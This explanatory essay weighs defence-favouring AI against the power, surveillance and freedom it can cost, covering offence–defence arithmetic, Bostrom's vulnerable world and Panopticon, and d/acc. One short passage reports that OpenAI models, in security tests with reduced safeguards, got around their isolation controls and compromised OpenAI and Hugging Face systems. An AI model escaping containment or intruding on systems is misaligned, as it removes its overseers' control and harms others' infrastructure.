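# The safety benefits of defence-favouring AI and its costs in power, surveillance and freedom

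## What defence-favouring AI is and what it can cost

Defence-favouring AI is artificial intelligence that, on balance, makes defence cheaper or more reliable relative to attack. The attacks include computer intrusion, engineered disease, terrorism and disinformation. The defences range from programs that repair faulty code to systems that search medical records for the start of an outbreak. Some of these defences work only if someone runs them for everyone else, and whoever runs them gains power over the people they protect. The debate is about how much of that power is worth accepting, and against which threats.

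### The offence–defence balance

The offence–defence balance, a concept from the study of war, compares the cost of attacking successfully with the cost of preventing or surviving the attack. According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), the term can also refer to the extent of the damage. In 1995, Sean Lynn-Jones, a scholar of international security, expressed the balance as a ratio. If a state must spend $3 million on its forces to defeat a neighbour that spends $1 million on defence, the balance is 3:1.

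Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, point out two assumptions in this definition. It implies that $6 million would be just enough against $2 million, which need not be true, and it treats every attack as either a certain success or a certain failure. They start instead from a function,

E[S] = F(A, D),

where A is what the attacker invests, D is what the defender invests, and E[S] is the degree of success the attacker can expect. One measure of the balance is then

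D / min{A : F(A, D) = S*},

that is, the defender's investment divided by the smallest attacking investment that achieves some chosen level of success, S*. In Lynn-Jones's example this comes to one third. A higher number means an easier attack.

The ratio can move as both sides spend more, even if neither gains on the other. A wall along half a border does little good, because the attacker goes round it, while a wall along the whole border is far more than twice as useful. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's models of ground invasions and of attacks through undiscovered software flaws, growing investment favours the attacker at first and the defender later. A much simpler calculation illustrates this. Suppose a program contains 100 flaws, the attacker and defender each find each flaw independently with probability p, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. On average, the attacker then knows of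 100 × p × (1 − p) flaws that the defender has missed. That is 9 flaws when p is 0.1, 25 when p is 0.5, 9 again when p is 0.9, and about 1 when p is 0.99. AI that raises p for both sides could therefore help attackers at first and defenders later.

The benefits of defence-favouring AI depend heavily on defenders repairing the flaws they find. Many organisations struggle to implement even basic security practices, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), and an attacker needs only one weakness. The number of flaws may also change. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites the researcher Andrew Lohn's conclusion that AI will probably produce more products to defend, and more complex ones, though it may also help people design systems with fewer weaknesses.

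### Dual use

A capability is dual-use when it serves both harm and protection. Finding software flaws is the clearest case. *Project Glasswing* (2026), an announcement by Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, reports that the model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws by April 2026. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. An intruder who knew of the flaw could have exploited it, but Anthropic reported it to OpenBSD's maintainers, who repaired the code. The same model could have served either purpose, depending on who had it, whom they told, and whether anyone was in a position to fix the problem.

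The balance therefore depends on how and where a model is used, and it makes little sense to call a model defensive in itself. Garfinkel and Dafoe define an offence–defence balance relative to a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors. Rebecca Slayton of Cornell University takes a similar view in International Security's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017). Her example is Stuxnet, the American and Israeli computer attack on Iran's nuclear enrichment facilities. Breaking into information systems is often cheap, but Stuxnet probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran, and it delayed the nuclear programme by less than three months. Sabotaging the centrifuges required detailed knowledge of a physical process, and most of that knowledge was not on any computer the attackers could break into.

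Some parts of biology may favour attackers even when defenders have the better AI. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a very capable protein predictor that still may not easily find cures for toxic agents developed with a somewhat weaker model.

Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) made an early attempt to list what the balance between offence and defence depends on in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*. They derived six factors from known examples of harmful and protective uses.

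| Factor | What it covers | How it can cut both ways |
|---|---|---|
| Raw capability | The range and depth of what the system can do | A model that predicts protein structures can help to find treatments or to design harmful agents |
| Accessibility and control | Who can use the system, at what cost and under what checks | Free access equips defenders and attackers alike |
| Adaptability | How easily users can modify the system or transfer its knowledge | Further training can produce a detector of malicious activity or remove a model's restraints |
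| Proliferation, diffusion and release | How the system spreads, and into which products | A staged release leaves time to correct mistakes but delays useful adoption |
| Safeguards and mitigations | Refusals, filters, monitoring and audits | These mainly restrain attack, and users of a highly adaptable system may get round them |
| Sociotechnical context | Law, public awareness and relations between states | Strong regulation can restrain misuse, while rivalry can pull research towards attack |

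The factors affect one another, and Corsi and colleagues single out access as a bottleneck because tight control limits what a system can do for both attackers and defenders. Their taxonomy is a checklist without measurements, which they leave to later work, so readers cannot use it to judge whether a given system favours attackers or defenders overall. They also treat society as a single party that AI either endangers or protects. This makes models easier to compare, but leaves little room to consider what the people who run a defence can do to everyone else.

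### Three ways to defend

That question is more pressing for some kinds of defence than for others. AI can protect people by hardening targets, watching for attacks, or denying attackers the means to attack.

Hardening makes the target itself more difficult to damage. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, the shared components programmers use to build other software. Such a proof establishes mathematically that the code has the property. Anyone can use these libraries without asking permission or identifying themselves. Somebody had to pay for the work and supply the model, but the finished code does not depend on the supplier's continued cooperation.

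Watching means looking for an attack that is under way or being prepared. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites research indicating that general-purpose AI may support the early detection and containment of biological threats. A hospital can watch its own wards, but an outbreak spread thinly over many towns may show up only in their combined records, so someone has to combine them. Detecting a plot requires more, because the watcher has to look through the messages, movements or purchases of a great many people, nearly all of them innocent. This is preventive policing, which tries to stop forbidden acts before they happen.

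Denial keeps the means of attack away from those who might misuse them. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release and gave access to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. In October it opened a three-tier access programme to which security teams can apply. Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) reports that OpenAI also favours tiers, which depend on the user's identity, purpose and security arrangements. A company that restricts access this way has to find out who the applicants are and what they intend, so denial usually involves some watching.

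Denying attackers a capability also fails if another supplier provides it. Attackers can turn to an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run on suitable hardware. Bengio and colleagues note that they can then work offline and outside any oversight. A company can withhold its own model by itself, but withholding a capability from the whole world would require an authority over every company and state that has it.

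Hardening therefore tends to need a central operator least, watching more, and denial most. But a government could harden computers by forcing updates onto every machine, and hospitals could exchange warnings without a central operator.

### What protection can cost

In a report guided by over 100 experts, Bengio and colleagues treat the balance between attack and defence as something people can influence, partly through choices about access to models, research funding and standards for deployment. They warn that work on defensive AI may also speed up offensive capabilities, and that overly broad restrictions may slow the spread of defensive tools. Defenders in critical sectors also have to wait until tools are proven reliable, which attackers do not. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations and list how to steer the balance towards safety as an open question. They describe the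 evidence that most protective measures work against AI-related harms as sparse.

The same report, citing *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025) by Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Séb Krier, says that AI systems that analyse vast streams of data to make society more legible to its government could also enable surveillance and social control. It mentions this possibility in one sentence, without a supporting case. This kind of dual use differs from that of a tool for finding flaws, which can help either an attacker or a defender. The defender can use the same monitoring system both to protect the public and to rule it. The offence–defence balance doesn't capture this difference, because a police force that stops every plot counts as a success for defence whether or not the public can remove the people who command it.

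The first of four costs is concentration of power, in which a few people can decide for the rest and nobody can effectively check them. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, draw on the sociologist Max Weber to define power as the ability to get the outcomes one favours, even when others resist. In the extreme case, a small group uses AI to disempower most people severely and in a way that nobody can meaningfully contest or undo. That would be a form of lock-in, an arrangement of power or values that has become almost impossible to reverse. Rulers have historically needed soldiers, officials and workers who could refuse to cooperate, and Stead and Hobbs fear that AI could remove that need.

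The pursuit of defence can lead to concentrated power. According to *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), centralised AI systems suit authoritarian uses because fewer institutions can veto them, and a security crisis was a prominent factor behind most of the systems it examines. It also finds risks in fragmented systems, where it may be unclear who is responsible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentrated access to AI nor its wide diffusion is automatically safe, and that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why the available means of correction would fail.

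Surveillance is the collection of information about many people to find the few who are dangerous. It is a cost even if the watcher never acts on most of what it learns, because the records remain and a later government may want to use them for something else. Loss of freedom means that people can no longer do things they otherwise could. For example, a company turns down a security researcher's application to use a model, or a citizen stops going to political meetings because cameras record who attends. The two costs often occur together, but either can occur alone, as when a blanket ban is imposed without monitoring anyone or when a watcher records everything but forbids nothing.

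The last drawback is dependence on a protector that can fail or withdraw. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) a month in work that includes protecting its networks, and that Ukraine's digital ministry uses the company's tools to defend civilian infrastructure. AI does seem to help defenders. The EU's cyber agencies describe a review of 27 software projects with several companies' models, in which maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 potential problems they assessed. These examples suggest how widely defenders would be affected if a provider withdrew, but they don't show one doing so.

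OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (2026) acknowledges that, during internal security tests with reduced safeguards, the company's models got around the controls meant to isolate them. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### Four positions

People who accept most of this still disagree about what to build. Supporters of centralised defence think some threats are too dangerous to leave to voluntary precautions, so one authority, or a few, must be able to watch, refuse or stop others. Supporters of distributed defence want protection that many people and organisations can run for themselves without an authority's permission. d/acc, a programme proposed by the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, has the same aim. Others regard concentrated power as the greater danger and would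 limit what any protector can do, even if that meant less protection. Supporters of differential access would give vetted defenders a more capable AI system than everyone else gets, or give it to them earlier, to use what OpenAI calls a "defender's window" before advanced offensive capabilities become widely available.

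## The case for centralised defence

The best-known argument for centralised defence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He argues that to survive the discovery of an easy way to cause mass destruction, a civilisation would need far more power to watch and stop people than governments have today.

### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has drawn many balls but no black one, which Bostrom puts down to luck.

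Bostrom's main illustration is an alternative history of nuclear weapons. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom imagines that a bomb had instead needed only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Any science student could eventually have worked out how to destroy a city, and some people would have destroyed one.

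The vulnerable world hypothesis generalises from this case. It holds that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has moved far enough out of what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half of that 15 per cent.

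The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the present state of the world. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns. They also cannot reliably solve global problems when their vital security interests conflict. People's motives vary widely. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too.

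Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

### Four types of vulnerability

| Type | Example | How it leads to devastation | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Easy nukes" | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the few people who want it can cause it | Preventive policing in every state |
| 2a | "Safe first strike": the nuclear power that attacks first escapes retaliation | A few powerful actors have strong incentives to use destructive weapons | Global governance |
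| 2b | "Worse global warming": the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide | A great many people gain from slightly harmful acts, and the harm adds up | Global governance, sometimes with more policing |
| 0 | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment converts the planet into an exotic form of matter | Well-meaning people go ahead after ordinary checks and are unlucky | More caution from everyone able to use the technology |

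The argument for watching individuals rests mainly on Type 1 vulnerabilities, which depend on how easy an attack is and how much damage it does. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive in a world where five semi-skilled people could build one bulky, low-yield nuclear device in a year. If they could instead make a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, he expects civilisation would last only a few years. Al-Qaeda and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons.

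### Why narrower measures fall short

Secrecy is the obvious first response to a dangerous discovery, but it is hard to maintain. In the imagined history, Szilard has to persuade other physicists not to publish. Few will listen unless he explains why, but explaining spreads the idea. A ban on nuclear physics would leave expelled students and lecturers guessing at the reason, and some would guess correctly. Others might publish on principle. In the late 1970s, the American magazine *The Progressive* published information about the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy. The article's author thought official secrecy protected the nuclear establishment from scrutiny. Even a perfectly kept secret would not stop scientists in other countries from making the same discovery.

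Restricting materials works when an attack needs something scarce. It has helped limit the spread of real nuclear weapons, but no government could collect all the world's glass, metal and batteries. Deterrence works on people who care about being caught, but Bostrom's apocalyptic residual includes people who don't, so even certain punishment would not prevent every attack.

Bostrom considers a general halt to invention unrealistic and so harmful that it would itself be a catastrophe. He favours slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, which he calls differential technological development. For instance, air filters and outbreak monitoring should come before tools that make pathogens easier to engineer. This can delay a catastrophe, but it gives no lasting protection if destruction remains easier than defence.

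The narrower measures can still help. Bostrom recommends background checks for staff in some laboratories, and would have a few closely monitored companies synthesise DNA as a service so that fewer people own the machines. He claims that such measures protect against particular black balls, whereas a general solution has to work against any black ball, including one that nobody foresaw.

### Two missing capacities

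Bostrom concludes that general protection requires two capacities that the world lacks. The first is preventive policing reliable enough to stop any individual or small group, including people whom no punishment would deter. The second is global governance strong enough to make states cooperate when they have powerful reasons not to.

Some arithmetic shows how demanding the first capacity is. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the undeterrable part of the apocalyptic residual, though he gives no measurement. If the figure is one in a million, a world of eight billion people contains 8,000 of them. If each could destroy a city and the police stop 99.9 per cent of them, eight attacks still succeed. The table extends the calculation, assuming the attackers act independently.

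| Share of attackers stopped | Expected number of successful attacks | Chance that no attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 80 | Practically zero |
| 99.9% | 8 | 0.03% |
| 99.99% | 0.8 | 45% |
| 99.999% | 0.08 | 92% |
| 99.9999% | 0.008 | 99.2% |

Gaps in coverage matter as much as mistakes. If 1 per cent of humanity lived outside the system, it would miss about 80 potential attackers however well it watched everyone else. A country of ten million people that refused to take part would contain about ten. Policing therefore depends on global governance. Bostrom writes that if one malicious act could start a pandemic that killed billions, it would be unacceptable for even one state to lack adequate controls. He compares a state that refused such controls, perhaps because its constitution protected privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

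A system this sensitive would also accuse innocent people. If it wrongly flagged one person in 10,000, it would flag about 800,000 innocent people, or a hundred for each of the 8,000 attackers it correctly flagged. Bostrom expects that after the destruction of a few major cities, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter.

The need for near-perfect policing is clearest when a single attack can kill billions. The exact size of the residual then hardly matters, because even one person in a billion would mean eight potential attackers. If each attack killed a million people, a residual of one in a million would not by itself make near-perfect policing necessary. It would take 1,200 attacks to reach Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent of the world's population, and stopping a little over 85 per cent of the attackers would keep the toll below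 that. Still, few people would accept the loss of more than a thousand cities, and panic could multiply the damage.

Better policing would do much less to prevent war between states, because governments that controlled everything within their borders could still destroy one another. Bostrom thinks better policing could even make Type 2a vulnerabilities worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on modern states' ability to tax, conscript and persuade their own citizens.

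### The High-tech Panopticon

To show what intensive surveillance might look like, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI uses hand movements, nearby objects and other cues to classify what the wearer is doing. If the AI detects something suspicious, it forwards the recording to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors, such as most buildings and vehicles.

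Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of the other uses such a system could have. He includes some protections. Software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces until an investigation needs them, and both AI and human supervisors monitor the officers. In one variation, 100 randomly chosen citizens watch an anonymised recording, which goes to the authorities only if at least ten of them think it deserves investigation. In another, only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear tags. That would be cheaper and less intrusive, but it would miss any attacker not on the list.

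The system is conceivable only because of AI. Without it, monitoring eight billion people would take 80 million officers on duty at every moment, if each officer could follow 100 recordings at once. If AI reviews the recordings first, people need to examine only what it flags.

Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP if the price fell to about US$140 a person a year, a hypothetical figure that he does not itemise. For eight billion people the total is $1.12 trillion, which is under 1 per cent if world GDP exceeds $112 trillion. He suggests that at this price the system might pay for itself through savings on ordinary crime, courts and prisons.

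### What Bostrom concludes

Bostrom's conclusion is narrower than the Panopticon may suggest. He says the hypothesis gives a reason for stronger preventive policing and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He offers "no judgment about the overall balance" of arguments for and against. He says almost nothing about the disadvantages because he thinks they are already well known, and he warns readers not to infer that they are weak.

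The argument also supports only particular powers. A government would need to be able to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, such as destroying a city, but not to enforce every law or popular opinion. Global governance would have to prevent devastating conflicts, but could leave states to disagree about most other things. The hypothesis does not require it to be democratic, and one superpower able to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency would be enough.

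Bostrom argues that it could be too late to build the system once a black ball appears. Building a reliable surveillance system would take years, but there might be only days or hours of warning, for example if a blogger explained how to turn a newly published laboratory result into a weapon. International agreements are even slower. The superpowers lived with the threat of nuclear annihilation for decades and achieved only limited disarmament.

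Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it unused. He accepts that this would be a step towards "turnkey totalitarianism", and suggests structured transparency as a safeguard. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might reduce the risk of tyranny if the alternative is a hasty one begun in a crisis. This argument depends on the early project replacing the later one. He concedes in a note that even a system that worked as intended might inspire others that lack the same democratic safeguards.

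### A monopoly on advanced AI

In Bostrom's paper, AI is mostly used for surveillance. Felix Choussat, in the forum essay *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, is more concerned with AI as the source of black balls. He argues that advanced AI could help people design cheap and enormously destructive weapons, and that the cost of training a system with any given ability falls quickly as algorithms improve. More and more people could then obtain such weapons.

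Choussat expects some of these weapons to be impossible, or far too expensive, to defend against. The threat of retaliation may restrain a few states, but it becomes less reliable with every additional actor. The remaining option is to stop the weapons from spreading, which only an authority with a decisive advantage over everyone else could do. He expects the American and Chinese governments to nationalise the first laboratories to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The two governments might then take over the AI supply chain and ensure that every later system served their shared goals. Other people could still use AI for purposes such as medical research, but only versions that could not help with weapons.

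Choussat argues against d/acc that a single cheap weapon that defenders could not stop would defeat a strategy of spreading AI widely, even if they could stop most attacks. His candidates for such a weapon include misaligned superintelligence, which would pursue goals its makers did not intend, and mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones. He adds that most people might live well under a centralised monopoly. He wrote the essay in two hours to invite disagreement.

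His argument moves too quickly from the existence of weapons that nobody can block to the need for a monopoly on AI. Nuclear missiles are already very hard to intercept, yet treaties and the scarcity of fissile material have kept the number of nuclear states to nine without a monopoly on physics research. If an AI-designed weapon needed a rare ingredient or an unusual machine, governments could control that instead of monopolising AI. The case for a monopoly is strongest for weapons that people could make from common materials once they had the design, as in Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario.

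A monopoly could also require extensive surveillance. As long as training an advanced model takes an enormous data centre, inspectors can watch a few buildings, but as the cost falls they have to watch smaller ones too. Choussat himself says that early proliferation makes later enforcement more invasive and less effective. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026), another forum essay, argues that spreading very powerful AI widely would not avoid the problem, because somebody would still have to stop people from using it to make new weapons or even more powerful AI. As factories and computers became smaller and more scattered, this would take something like a panopticon, and whoever ran it would hold the concentrated power that wide distribution was meant to prevent.

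The same essay concedes that many parties might run such a panopticon together, using encryption and AI systems that anyone could check. It also says that distributing today's open-weight models probably makes the world safer. Its argument applies to future systems that could invent superweapons or rapidly improve themselves. It favours a slowdown over either monopoly or proliferation.

A reader who replied to Choussat drew the opposite conclusion from cheap weapons, arguing that rulers exploited ordinary people until firearms allowed a peasant to kill a knight, and that democracy followed because the masses had become dangerous. The reader thought a world in which only a few governments could threaten anyone would resemble North Korea, where nuclear weapons protect the rulers and the citizens have nothing comparable. The history is doubtful, since China had gunpowder from the ninth century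 and remained a monarchy for another thousand years. The reader also assumed that a handful of people could harm the strongest powers but never defeat them. If a handful could kill everyone, their weapons would no longer protect the public from its rulers.

### Whether the danger is growing

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), a reply to an early version of Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson questions whether small groups are becoming more destructive. He had not seen any data series to support the common claim that guns, germs, computer hacking and other means let them do more damage than before. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone 2,000 years earlier. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon had about the same theoretical lethality per dollar.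 The heavier weapons also needed large support teams, and Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors could do.

This is good evidence against a steady increase in danger up to 2018, but weaker evidence against a sudden discovery, which is what a black ball would be. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Michael Nielsen (2023) recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who knew a great deal about explosives, insisted that the atomic bomb would never go off. A few decades earlier, experts would have thought it absurd that two lumps of metal could explode and destroy a city.

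Nielsen also estimates that the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000 if bought as electricity. Large modern bombs cost even less, around $8,000 a kilotonne. We therefore depend on obstacles other than the cost of energy to keep nuclear weapons out of most people's hands.

A long record of safety can reflect ignorance of how to cause a disaster. Nielsen illustrates this with an imagined planet whose atmosphere is carbon dioxide and whose sand is magnesium grains with a thin protective coating. Ordinary fires would go out there, so its inhabitants might not know what fire was. Once they understood enough chemistry, one of them could start a blaze that spread across the planet. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry, but the example does not depend on the details.

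He concludes that nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns every technology people might ever invent. This helps Bostrom against anyone who is sure the world is safe, but it also limits what his argument can support. If the case for surveillance is only as strong as the probability of a black ball, and people estimate that probability largely from intuition, they can reasonably disagree about how much freedom to give up. Nielsen takes the danger seriously but still thinks people should be extremely hesitant to accept a regime like the Panopticon. He suspects there are other ways out, and asks whether surveillance could come with strong guarantees that it would preserve liberty.

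### Whether faster progress could protect us

Some defenders of open technological progress reply that inventions can also protect against the dangers of other inventions. Cheap vaccines, better protective equipment or stronger immune systems might deal with an engineered pathogen without anyone watching the population. On this view, society should invent more things at once, so that protections are more likely to arrive in time.

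To see how this could work, suppose the urn contains ten balls, including one black ball and its antidote, and civilisation survives if it draws the antidote before the black ball or with it. Drawing one ball at a time gives a 50 per cent chance of survival. Drawing two at a time raises the chance to about 56 per cent, because the black ball and its antidote may come out together, and drawing five at a time raises it to about 72 per cent. Faster progress could also shorten the dangerous period between a weapon and its antidote.

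The calculation assumes that an antidote works as soon as someone invents it. In practice, a vaccine has to be made and distributed to billions of people, while an attacker may need to release a pathogen only once. The calculation also assumes that every black ball has an antidote. Bostrom accepts that protective technology can end a period of vulnerability, but he doubts that it always will. He counts a technology as a Type 1 vulnerability only if existing protections are not enough.

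The defenders of open progress have a better point about restrictions, which can hold back antidotes as well as weapons. Bostrom would discourage research on using lasers to enrich uranium because it could make bombs easier to build, but the same method could produce fuel for nuclear power. Companies that wanted it for electricity would probably obey a ban, while a government that wanted a bomb might ignore it, so the ban could stop mainly the harmless uses. Some restrictions may still work, but a central authority would have to predict both what a technology could do and who would comply.

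### Failure at the centre

Hanson's second complaint is that Bostrom looks for new advantages of strong government without looking equally hard for new disadvantages. Citing the legal saying that "bad cases make bad law", Hanson argues that one extreme but unlikely disaster may seem to justify more government, but another could count against it, and it is hard to weigh the two.

*World Government Risks Collective Suicide* compares a world government to someone whose mood changes every month and who would die in any month of suicidal mood. That person needs about 1,000 safe months in a row to live for 83 years, and a world government would need a similarly unbroken run of sane decisions. Even if the chance of a fatal mistake were only 0.1 per cent a year, the government would have about a 37 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years. In a world of many competing powers, others can take the place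 of one that destroys itself.

One of Hanson's readers objects that constitutions exist partly to stop sudden changes of mood from becoming policy, and that a world government might reduce the number of people able to start a nuclear war. Hanson's comparison also assumes that each power's failure stays local, which he acknowledges may not hold when a single power is strong enough to bring down civilisation. If many powers had weapons that destructive, competition would add to the danger, because any one power could make the fatal mistake.

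Bostrom concedes much of this. He calls a world government a single point of failure and says political progress might end for good if a harmful ideology or interest group captured it. He also imagines rulers whose AI police could suppress any resistance and whose robots had replaced human workers. Such rulers would have less to fear from killing much of their population, though he thinks that in many cases they would also have less reason to.

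Even an authority with the power to prevent disaster might not use it for that purpose. Governments already subsidise farming and fossil fuels in ways that harm the public, because well-organised groups benefit. Uniting states under one authority would not remove the pressure from such groups. The authority might also keep dangerous weapons for itself, and Bostrom mentions that it could hold a nuclear arsenal in case anyone else tried to build one. He writes that effective global governance would make the problem of dangerous weapons trivial, but for these reasons a global authority might not be effective.

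### Whether oppression creates more attackers

The arithmetic so far has used a fixed number of potential attackers. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Milan Ćirković argues that totalitarian rule could increase that number. He names the effect after a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. During China's Cultural Revolution, Ye Wenjie watches Red Guards beat her father to death. She comes to despise humanity and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism has radicalised a significant part of the apocalyptic residual. Surveillance meant to catch would-be destroyers could then create more of them, which would seem to justify more surveillance.

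The mechanism is plausible, but a novel and general studies of totalitarianism cannot show how large the effect would be. Bostrom does not discuss it directly, but he argues that halving the residual would reduce Type 1 risk by only about 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows whether it would take one attacker, ten, a hundred or several thousand to devastate civilisation. Halving the residual moves it by only 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so if the uncertainty covers four orders of magnitude and each is equally likely, the risk falls by about 7.5 percentage points. By the same reasoning, an oppressive system that doubled the residual would increase the risk only modestly.

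Doubling the number of potential attackers from 8,000 to 16,000 would make the police's task harder. A system that stopped 99.9 per cent of them would miss 16 instead of eight, and would have to halve its failure rate to get back to eight. Ćirković accepts that efforts to deradicalise people would not reduce the number of potential attackers to zero, but thinks they could buy time. He presents this as an addition to Bostrom's proposals, and defends Bostrom against critics who read his paper as a general call for more surveillance. In an unlucky enough world, he writes, something like the Panopticon might be necessary.

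Ćirković also proposes mapping possible technologies in advance, so that researchers could recognise black balls and leave them in the urn. Bostrom's differential technological development needs some knowledge of this kind, since nobody can slow a dangerous technology without first recognising it. But Bostrom points out that assessing risks can create them by spreading dangerous information. A detailed map of the technologies most able to destroy civilisation would also help the apocalyptic residual, and someone would have to decide who could see it.

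## The case for distributed defence

Central protection always gives somebody the power to decide what others may build, know or do. d/acc is the best-known attempt to defend people without giving anyone that power. Vitalik Buterin proposed it in November 2023, after the investor Marc Andreessen published a manifesto calling for more enthusiasm about technology and markets.

Buterin (2023), in *My techno-optimism*, shares much of that enthusiasm. He points out that life expectancy rose so much over the past century that the two world wars appear only as dips in the trend, and he thinks delaying technology by even a decade would be extremely harmful. But he doubts that the pursuit of profit will produce the right inventions by itself. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and he accepts that kind of cooperation. His objection is to plans that involve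 "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power" and hoping they use it wisely.

### Two aims

Just over a year later, Buterin (2025) defined the programme in *d/acc* as building technologies that shift the offence–defence balance towards defence without giving central authorities more power. The "d" stands for decentralised, democratic, differential and defensive, and "acc" for acceleration.

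Buterin thinks the two aims belong together because free political arrangements do best when defence is easy. When defence is hard, he expects a war of all against all and eventually rule by the strongest.

When defence is easy, authorities also have less to do. The police have less reason to invade people's privacy in search of hackers if computers are secure, and people have less reason to fight over censorship if they can filter out abuse and scams themselves. Buterin came to appreciate this while advising Gitcoin Grants, which tops up donations to public projects. When some of the money went to Twitter influencers whom other users disliked, he proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's funding. Many people hated the idea, and he concluded that communities find it much harder to agree on punishments than on rewards. This is a reason to prefer defences that make punishment unnecessary.

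He divides defensive technology into four domains. Cyber defence differs from information defence in how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is.

| Domain | Examples from Buterin's essays | What people can do for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Infrastructure that still works when supply chains break | Live through a war or disaster without distant suppliers |
| Biological | Air filters, cheap tests, openly published vaccines | Avoid infection, or make a treatment locally |
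| Cyber | Hardened operating systems, security chips in phones, cryptographic proofs | Protect their devices, or prove their citizenship without giving a name |
| Information | Community Notes, prediction markets | Judge a claim without an official censor |

Some of these tools are less distributed than they look. Starlink, the satellite network that Buterin praises for keeping Ukraine connected, is owned by a single company. So is X, where Community Notes attaches corrections to posts once users from across the political spectrum have approved them. People can use both services without a government's permission, but the owner of each can still switch it off.

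### What is left without each part

Without the emphasis on defence, d/acc becomes a decentralised version of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. Buterin accepts that this approach might prevent one group from ruling the world. But as long as attack is easier than defence, he expects either a catastrophe or a protector who takes charge and never gives up power. Spreading AI widely also does nothing by itself to stop AI systems from becoming more powerful than people.

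Without decentralisation, people accept central control in exchange for safety. Buterin quotes an extreme case, the "freedom tag" in Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon. A milder case is secrecy in biotechnology, where the makers of food and vaccines resist public scrutiny.

The alternative to acceleration is to try to slow technology or economic growth. Buterin thinks this gives up large benefits and rewards whoever cheats. He acknowledges that restraint has worked so far against the spread of nuclear weapons, but says that such strategies cannot work forever. They may not need to, since a restriction that held for a few decades could give defenders time to prepare. Buterin himself later proposes a much shorter one.

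### When the centre causes the harm

Buterin rejects a central protector mainly because "the center is often itself the source of risk". He gives three examples from the Covid-19 pandemic. Several major governments funded gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them, and he says this may have caused the pandemic. The World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that Covid is airborne. Compulsory distancing and vaccine mandates led to a political backlash that he thinks may last for decades.

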